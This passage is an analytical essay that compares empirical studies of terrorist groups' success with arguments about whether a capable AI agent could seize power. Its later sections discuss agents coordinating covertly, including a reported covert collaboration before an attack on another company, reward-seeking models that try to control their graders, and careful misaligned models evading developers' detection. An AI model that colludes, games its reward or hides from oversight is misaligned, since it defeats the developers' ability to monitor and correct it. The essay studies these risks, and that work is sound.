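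A group's strength could explain part of this pattern. Only a large force can kill hundreds of people a month, and large forces get better offers in negotiations. A rebel army that controls half a country will usually kill more people and have more bargaining power than a band of fifty in the hills, even if killing civilians gains it nothing.

Much of the disagreement with Fortna probably comes from what the researchers counted as terrorism. Thomas counted attacks on any nonmilitary target, including government officials and property, and classed 45 of her 106 groups as users of terrorism, while Fortna classed 24 of 104. Thomas's theory is also about selective attacks, in which rebels punish people who cooperate with the government and show others that the state cannot protect them. Fortna studied indiscriminate violence, which Thomas accepts can backfire, and deliberately left out the kind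 that rebels use to control the population.

Both results could therefore be right. Killing a mayor who works with the government may push the government toward talks, while bombing a market makes it less willing to sign an agreement. This would also fit Abrahms's argument about how people infer a group's aims, because an attack on an official points to a political grievance more clearly than an attack on shoppers.

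Their outcomes differ too. A group could enter talks more often after its attacks and still never reach an agreement. Thomas mentions that Nigeria's government repeatedly offered to negotiate with Boko Haram around 2013, as the group was killing thousands of people. Those offers did not lead to a peace agreement.

### Attacks close to chance

All these studies compare groups that chose their tactics for reasons researchers can only partly observe. Another approach is to look for situations in which something close to chance determines who experiences terrorism, then compare people who did and did not experience it, much as in an experiment.

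Getmansky and Zeitzoff (2014), in *Terrorism and voting*, used the range of rockets from Gaza to study how the threat of attack affects voting. Palestinian groups began firing rockets at southern Israel in 2001, and the rockets' range increased over the years. The increases depended on engineering and supplies, not on how people in a particular town were going to vote, so a town that had just come within range should have been similar to one slightly beyond it, apart from the threat.

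The calculation compares how much the vote changed in each set of towns. Suppose the right-wing vote rises from 50 to 57 percent in towns that have come within range, and from 50 to 53 percent in towns still out of range. The 3-point rise in the out-of-range towns estimates what would have happened without the threat, so the threat accounts for the other 4 points. This works only if the vote would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both sets of towns, which is plausible for neighboring towns but less so for towns far apart.

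In the real elections, Getmansky and Zeitzoff found that the right-wing share of the vote was 2 to 6 percentage points higher in places within rocket range. Elster (2019), in *Rockets and votes*, used property damage claims to measure how heavily rockets had hit each place between 1999 and 2015. An additional thousand claims raised the right-wing share by about 4 points. She attributes the shift to actual rocket fire rather than the threat of it, so towns within range may have moved right mainly because rockets had landed there.

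Earlier research on other kinds of attack found a similar shift. Berrebi and Klor (2008), in *Are Voters Sensitive to Terrorism?*, estimated that an attack within three months of an election raised local support for the right-wing bloc by 1.35 percentage points. In a contest between two blocs, the other bloc loses the same amount, so the gap between them changes by 2.7 points. That could decide a close national election if the whole country reacted the same way.

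This approach is useful because it rules out differences between groups as an explanation, since the same organizations fired the rockets at every town. Their weakness, incompetence or love of comradeship cannot explain why one town moved to the right and another did not, so something about the attacks themselves changed people's votes.

It is less clear whether the change hurt the attackers' cause. Votes for right-wing parties look like the hardening that Abrahms predicted, but those parties were moving to the left. Gould and Klor also found that Israelis were more willing to give up territory after a limited number of attacks, and that this effect was stronger among traditionally right-wing groups. A voter could therefore move to a right-wing party and still be more willing than before to accept a withdrawal. Gould and Klor concluded that terrorism had shifted Israeli politics as a whole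 toward concessions, but they did not compare terrorism with nonviolent methods.

Comparisons between towns also miss any effect that the whole country shares. If a bombing in one city makes all Israelis equally angry, it creates no difference between towns, even though opinion has changed a great deal. Such a study could therefore find local softening while the nation as a whole was hardening, or the reverse.

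Evidence from the Madrid train bombings of March 2004 comes closer to measuring a change in policy. The bombings killed more than 190 people three days before a national election. Spaniards living abroad had already voted, so the economist José Montalvo compared the change in their votes since earlier elections with the change among people who voted after the attack. He estimated that the bombings had lost the governing conservatives a large number of votes. The conservatives lost the election, and the new Socialist government withdrew Spanish troops from Iraq.

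The attack probably helped change Spanish policy, but the circumstances were unusual. Before the bombings, the Socialists had already promised to withdraw, and the polls had been fairly close. Many voters also felt the government had misled them by blaming the Basque group ETA. Voters moved to the left in Spain but to the right in Israel, so the political effect of an attack seems to depend heavily on the choice voters face.

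A shift in one election or opinion poll is still far from a victory for the group. The attackers benefit only if changed opinions change votes, the votes change policy, and the new policy is something the group wanted. Chance comparisons provide the strongest evidence about opinions and votes, where thousands of people supply the data, and the weakest evidence about whether the group achieved its aims.

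### The same dispute over nonviolent campaigns

Scholars of civil resistance have had much the same argument about selection. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan found that nonviolent campaigns against governments succeeded about twice as often as violent ones. They argued that nonviolence attracts more participants because joining a march takes less training and sacrifice than joining an army.

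Dahl, Gates and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for numbers*, replied that this advantage is available only to some movements. A campaign for a small minority's independence cannot draw the crowds that a campaign against a president whom almost everyone dislikes can. If movements choose the method that suits their numbers, popular movements will tend to choose nonviolence, but they would have had better prospects with either method.

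In Dahl and colleagues' model, violence is more effective than nonviolence for any given number of participants, but a movement can recruit many more people for nonviolent action. A handful of people can do real damage with violence but achieve almost nothing by demonstrating. The Greek group November 17 had about 20 active members, and its attacks reduced foreign investment and tourism revenue by about 12 percent, according to one estimate they cite, but the group did not achieve the revolution it wanted.

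Suppose a movement that uses violence has a 5 percent chance of success, plus one percentage point for every 1,000 fighters. If it uses nonviolence instead, its chance is one percentage point for every 5,000 protesters, and it can recruit 20 protesters for every fighter.

| | Could recruit | Chance with violence | Chance with nonviolence | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small movement | 1,000 fighters or 20,000 protesters | 6% | 4% | Violence |
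| Large movement | 10,000 fighters or 200,000 protesters | 15% | 40% | Nonviolence |

If each movement chooses the tactic that works better for it, a researcher will see nonviolence succeed 40 percent of the time and violence 6 percent. But without violence, the small movement would have succeeded only 4 percent of the time. In the selection equation, the gap of −34 percentage points is the sum of an effect of +2 for the movement that used violence and a selection effect of −36.

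Chenoweth and Stephan could also be right about many campaigns, since violence would have cut the large movement's chances from 40 to 15 percent. A method can be much better for movements that can use it and still be a poor choice for others.

The evidence fits the model in several respects. Dahl and colleagues found that nonviolent campaigns have far more active participants and larger potential audiences, and that ethnic movements are more likely to choose nonviolence when the ethnic group is larger. Movements also rarely change methods. Fewer than 10 percent of the campaigns in independent states in Chenoweth and Stephan's data did, so there are few chances to compare how the same movement fares using violence and using nonviolence.

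Controlling for the number of participants does not settle this dispute. If a movement is large because it is peaceful, comparing it only with equally large violent movements removes the benefit of nonviolence that Chenoweth and Stephan describe. The right comparison would match movements by the number of potential participants each had before choosing its method, which is much harder to measure.

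Most violent campaigns in these data are guerrilla or conventional wars, not campaigns against civilians, so the parallel with terrorism is imperfect. Fortna's study is a better test in this respect because it compares rebel groups with each other, and all of them had already chosen to fight.

### Competence, cohesion and motive

Fortna and Abrahms could control for a group's strength because researchers can estimate it. Nobody has comparable measures of how competent a group's leaders are, how well they control their members, or how much the members care about winning. Any of these traits could produce the pattern Fortna found.

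Incompetent leaders might attack crowds because they cannot plan anything harder, and they might also bargain badly. Poor control over fighters, or members who mainly want to stay together, could also lead to both attacks on civilians and failed negotiations. Groups with these problems could fail even if terrorism itself did not reduce their chances of success.

Skeptics of the link between smoking and lung cancer once suggested that an unknown trait caused people both to smoke and to develop the disease. In 1959 the statistician Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues worked out how strong such a trait would have to be, and their reasoning also applies to terrorist groups. Suppose terrorism has no effect, and only groups with disciplined leadership ever reach a settlement. If *q*₀ is the share of disciplined groups among those that avoid terrorism, and *q*₁ is their share among those that use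 it, then the groups that avoid terrorism will settle *q*₀/*q*₁ times as often.

Fortna's estimates imply that groups that avoided terrorism were 6.6 times as likely to settle as groups that used it. Suppose discipline explained this whole gap and only disciplined groups could settle. If 80 percent of the groups that avoided terrorism were disciplined, only about 12 percent of the groups that used it could have been. If undisciplined groups could also settle, but a tenth as often as disciplined ones, that share would fall to about 3 percent. Few people who study these groups would accept so large a difference, particularly since a long bombing campaign takes planning and discipline. One unmeasured trait is therefore unlikely to account for the whole gap.

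A difference between the groups themselves could still account for much of the gap in success. With only 24 users of terrorism, one or two more settlements among them would have reduced the ratio considerably. If the true ratio were 2, a trait found in 80 percent of one set of groups and 40 percent of the other would be enough to explain it, and a difference that size is plausible. Several traits could also combine, since a group with incompetent leaders is likely to have poor discipline too.

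The bias could also run in the other direction. If organizing terrorism takes unusual cohesion, the groups that use it will be better organized than other rebels of the same strength, and comparing equally cohesive groups would make terrorism look even less effective. Researchers cannot tell which bias is larger without measures of cohesion taken before the first attack.

A study that settled the question would begin with organizations that had a political grievance but had not yet used violence, including small ones and ones that would never use it. Researchers would record each organization's size, aims, leadership and members' commitments at the start, then follow the organizations for decades. They would record indiscriminate attacks, selective attacks and attacks on soldiers separately, and count partial concessions as well as victories. People who did not know which tactics a group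 had used would judge what it had achieved.

Even then, the groups would have chosen their own tactics, so the researchers would also need a nearly random event that pushed some groups toward terrorism. Attempts to kill a group's leaders are one possibility, because luck often decides whether they succeed, and Abrahms and Potter found that groups became less selective in their targets after losing leaders. But killing a leader also removes someone who might have negotiated a settlement. If such groups then reached fewer settlements, researchers could not tell whether the cause was the attacks on civilians or the loss of the leader.

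Victories are also too rare for any feasible study of them to be decisive. Suppose terrorism cut a group's chance of winning from 8 percent to 4 percent. Researchers would need about 550 groups that used terrorism and 550 that did not to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference at the usual significance level, even if they could assign the tactics at random. Fortna's study had 104 groups in all. Settlements and smaller concessions are more frequent, so studying them is more likely to provide an answer, provided researchers can agree on which ones count as successes.

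## What the record can show about a capable and coherent AI agent

The failures of terrorist groups sometimes come up in arguments about artificial intelligence. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal through a long series of actions with little human direction. Some researchers fear that a capable agent could acquire a goal nobody intended and take power from people to achieve it. Others find some reassurance in the record of terrorist groups. Terrorists have long had the means to kill and destroy but have rarely gained power that way, so perhaps an AI with destructive means would not gain power either.

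This argument seems to be more common in online discussion than in formal papers. One version is that far more people could do grave damage than ever try, so we should find out why before building drastic new defenses. That is sensible advice about human attackers, but applying it to AI takes a further step. Critics answer that an AI that wanted power would have good reason to behave well until it was likely to win, so it would not act like a terrorist group. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, describe the usual worry as an AI that pursues an unintended goal "with superhuman competence", a description few people would apply to the groups in the RAND count.

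Most of those groups had little destructive power to begin with. Aum Shinrikyo, a rich Japanese sect with trained scientists, was an exception. It attacked the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing 13 people, and the police arrested its leader two months later. The sect gained no power, but it is only one case.

Experts have also both overestimated and underestimated such threats. CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal published at the US military academy at West Point, discusses whether "the history of hype" about terrorists and weapons of mass destruction holds lessons for today. It also notes that before September 11 senior American officials discounted al-Qaida, despite a stream of CIA warnings, because they were preoccupied with hostile states.

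A more basic problem is that the argument assumes an AI would try to gain power as terrorists do, by hurting people until a government gives in. Suppose attacking civilians would give an agent a 4 percent chance of getting what it wants, and patient cooperation would give it a 20 percent chance. A coherent agent would cooperate, and its chance would be 20 percent however rarely attacks succeed. If Abrahms is right about the tactic, an agent that knew the evidence would have a reason to avoid attacking civilians but not to give up its goal.

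AI companies mostly worry about risks other than coercion. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a long section on misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. The section covers the risk that a model might misuse its access inside an organization to distort that organization's work or decisions. Such a model would not be bargaining with anyone, so a frightened public's refusal to bargain would not stop it.

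### Which explanations carry over

The record of terrorism is therefore relevant mainly to an AI that needs concessions from people. Even then, the political scientists might not accept extending their explanations to AI, because they were explaining human groups. The table sorts the explanations by what they depend on.

| Why terrorist groups may fail | Depends on | Would it apply to a capable AI agent? |
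|---|---|---|
| The public thinks the attackers want to destroy society | Victims | Probably |
| The government does not trust a promise to stop | Victims | Probably, perhaps more strongly |
| The state is strong enough to suppress them | Both sides | Only if the agent is weaker than its opponents |
| They are few and poor | Attackers | Not necessarily |
| Leaders cannot control members | Attackers | Not necessarily, though copies of an agent might act differently |
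| Members want company more than victory | Attackers | There is no obvious reason to expect it |
| They overestimate their chances | Attackers | Possibly |

Distrust could be a greater problem for an AI than for a rebel army. A rebel leader can sign an agreement in front of foreign mediators, and a government can judge the leader's sincerity by past conduct. An AI would have no such history, and people might be unable to confirm that every copy of it had accepted the deal. People who already feared AI might also quickly conclude that it wanted to destroy them. These are guesses, and Abrahms's theory of hostile inference is uncertain even for human attackers, since some attacks in Israel made people more willing to give up territory.

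People's distrust matters to an AI only as long as it needs their cooperation. Today's systems run on computers that people own, power and repair, so an AI that turned everyone against it would soon have trouble staying in operation. An agent that no longer depended on people would not have to persuade them of anything, and the record of terrorism contains no attacker like that.

The attackers' own limits are less likely to apply to an AI agent. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* describes terrorist groups as often conservative organizations that work under scarcity, uncertainty and intense pressure. Mistakes expose their networks and alienate their supporters, so they prefer cheap and reliable methods. An AI agent might have plenty of money and skill, and it has no evident need for comrades. Comradeship doesn't stop armies from winning wars anyway.

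But an agent that had to hide from its developers would share some of a secret group's difficulties. Its copies would have to communicate to work together, and a monitor could read each message. Being discovered would also hurt the agent's chances. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents in 2026. Developers can also retrain or shut down a model that misbehaves, and no government has that power over a terrorist.

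### How little the failures separate the two accounts

Whether an AI should expect to fail as terrorists do depends on how much of the terrorists' failure comes from the victims' reaction and how much from the groups themselves. Counting more failures is a poor way to separate these causes. Suppose a group wins only if it is strong, disciplined and determined enough to put real pressure on a government, and the government then gives in. The invented figures below describe two rival accounts of why groups fail.

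| | Group can apply real pressure | Government then gives in | Typical group wins | Attacker that can certainly apply pressure wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tactic fails | 60% | 5% | 3% | 5% |
| The actors are weak | 10% | 40% | 4% | 40% |

The accounts make almost the same prediction about a typical group, which fails with a chance of 0.97 under the first and 0.96 under the second. Now take 24 failures in a row, the number of groups in Fortna's sample that used terrorism without winning outright. The first account gives such a run a chance of 0.97²⁴, or about 48 percent, and the second gives it 0.96²⁴, or about 38 percent. Someone who began by thinking the accounts equally likely should now favor the first by

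(0.97/0.96)²⁴ ≈ 1.28 to 1

This raises the probability of the first account only from 50 to 56 percent. A single victory would more than cancel the increase, because a victory is three-quarters as likely under the first account as under the second, which would lower the odds in favor of the first account from 1.28 to about 0.96.

A capable AI attacker would have a 5 percent chance of success if the tactic is the problem, and a 40 percent chance if the problem is the groups that choose it. Someone who gave the two accounts equal weight before learning of the 24 failures would put the chance at 22.5 percent, and would lower it to about 20 percent afterwards. The failures would hardly change the forecast, even though it depends heavily on which account is true.

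Failures by strong attackers would be much more informative. If five groups were known to be strong, disciplined and determined, and all five failed, the odds would move to (0.95/0.60)⁵, or about 10 to 1 in favor of the first account. It would take more than 220 failures by typical groups to move the odds as far. So the poor results of states that bomb civilians, the nearest real case of a strong attacker, are stronger evidence here than the collapse of hundreds of tiny groups.

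Fortna compared rebels who used terrorism with rebels who avoided it, which is better evidence against the tactic than a count of how often terrorist groups fail. But nearly all the rebels she studied were weaker than the governments they fought, so the comparison cannot show how a much stronger attacker would do.

### Capability and coordination in current systems

The invented figures of 5 and 40 percent apply to an attacker with all the traits that terrorists supposedly lack. Current AI has some of these traits to a growing degree.

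METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's capability by its time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that horizons on a largely software-based set of tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. Public models have reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

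The rate of growth is better established than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. However, a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put a 27-hour horizon anywhere between about 12 and 62 hours.

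Models do worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Winning political power looks more like these tasks than like programming, because feedback is slow and ambiguous and other people are trying to stop you.

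Ordinary work is also harder for models than the benchmarks suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates based on METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimated task length was 33 times OpenAI's own figure and 41 times Google's.

A horizon of about a day is also far shorter than a campaign that lasts years. A plan with ten steps, each with a 50 percent chance of success and no second try, would work about once in a thousand attempts. An agent that could notice its mistakes and retry a failed step would do much better, so its ability to recover from errors may matter as much as its horizon.

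AI agents have worked together on a very large scale. *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (Chivers, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI's agents had solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. The company ran as many as 10,000 agents for 88 hours. No terrorist group in the RAND count could have directed that many people so closely, and most never had even 100 members.

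However, people did part of the coordinating. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) describes groups of agents that followed different lines of reasoning while OpenAI's researchers carried useful ideas between them. The agents also wrote their proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so they could test an argument without waiting for anyone's opinion, which is not possible in a political campaign.

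OpenAI wanted the cooperation in the mathematics run. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI agents also communicated and collaborated covertly before a July attack on another company, Hugging Face. That is some evidence that agents can coordinate without being told to, although a brief joint effort is much easier than holding an organization together for years.

### Whether capable models fail consistently or erratically

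A thousand copies of one model may still have a principal-agent problem even though they all have the same training, because the same model can behave differently each time it runs. Hägele and colleagues tested how much of models' error comes from this inconsistency and how much from a consistent bias.

They divided error into two parts, bias and variance:

error = bias² + variance

Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as variance divided by total error. Suppose the right answer is 0, and one model always answers 3 while another answers 3 half the time and −3 the other half. Both have an average squared error of 9, but the first model's error is all bias, which gives it an error-incoherence of 0, and the second's is all variance, which gives it an error-incoherence of 1. A model that consistently pursued the wrong goal would therefore have low error-incoherence.

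The researchers put the same questions to each model at least 30 times, using tests of science and general knowledge, software repairs and questions about safety. The models included Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. Errors became more incoherent as models reasoned longer or took more actions. Hard questions take longer, but that explained only part of the increase. When they split each question's answers into a longer and a shorter half, the longer answers were more incoherent but about as accurate.

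Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, errors tended to become less consistent as the models grew, though this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models of increasing size to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. Bias fell faster than variance as the models grew, which suggests that the larger models learned the goal sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily over many steps.

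Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. An agent that fails this way could do serious harm, but it would be badly suited to a long struggle for power. Averaging several answers reduced the variance in their tests, but in the real world an agent often cannot undo an action and try again.

These results are weaker evidence about the strongest current systems, because the models date from 2025 and capabilities have grown a great deal since then. Error-incoherence can also rise while a model becomes more consistent, because it measures the share of error that comes from variance. For example, if a model's total error falls from 10 to 2 and its variance falls from 5 to 1.6, its error-incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

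The tests also had clear right answers, so they left out an important source of bias. A company may train a model toward an objective that differs from what the company wants. Hägele and colleagues worry that if the objective is badly chosen, this difference would account for most of the error in more capable models, because they would make fewer other mistakes. A model could then very coherently pursue a goal nobody intended.

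### What a model might be pursuing

One such objective is reward. In reinforcement learning, a grader, often another program, scores a model's work, and training strengthens whatever behavior earned high scores. A model might learn to do what its users want or to get high scores from the grader.

The two kinds of model are hard to tell apart as long as the grader rewards what users want, because they then behave alike. One could test for the difference by teaching a model that its grader rewards one thing and its users want another, and seeing which it follows. Training on many different tasks might favor reward-seeking, because seeking a high grade would help on all of them, while a habit suited to one task would help only on that one.

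A reward-seeking model might neglect its assigned goal to get high scores, much as Abrahms thinks militants neglect their cause for friendship. But the consequences could be very different, because militants can have their friendships without winning power. The model might only try to earn high scores, but it might also try to control whatever determines them, and power would help it do that.

Researchers cannot yet reliably tell which of these a given model would do. Cotra writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether more powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish alignment test results, but it is hard to know whether training has simply taught the models to do well on the tests.

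### Cautions about strong agents and early failures

An AI agent could have none of terrorist groups' weaknesses and still fail. In the invented table, an attacker that is certain to be able to apply pressure loses 60 percent of the time, even under the explanation that favors it. The record doesn't support the 40 percent chance of winning, because it includes no such attacker. An AI would also face obstacles that terrorists never did, such as developers who can study and change it, and defenders with capable AI.

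The opposite mistake is to take comfort from the good behavior, or the clumsy misbehavior, of existing systems. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's best guess that, as of July 2026, Anthropic's models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, as Anthropic had claimed. METR based this judgment mainly on the models' limited capabilities, rather than on safeguards or alignment training. The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report.

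If they are right, the absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence of how stronger models would behave, just as the failure of a group of sixty is weak evidence of how an army would fare. This reason for reassurance may also not last. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again judged the risk from the July models to be low, this time the risk from AI that speeds up AI research. It added that those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

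Anthropic thinks severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in its newer models partly because of its experience with earlier ones. That inference is reasonable if the models are alike, but the company says one limit of its argument is that relevant capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale".

Detection adds another selection effect. Suppose 100 models would misbehave if they could, 80 of them erratic and 20 careful. If developers catch 90 percent of the erratic models and 10 percent of the careful ones, they catch 72 erratic models and two careful ones. Almost all the cases they study would then involve erratic models, even though 18 of the 26 models they missed were careful. Developers also create artificial situations to provoke misbehavior, and these could bias their cases the other way by producing conduct that would be rare in ordinary use.

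Timing would also bias the evidence. As with militant groups, the first agents to try would tend to be those that had most overestimated their chances, so their failure would be weak evidence about more capable agents that had waited.
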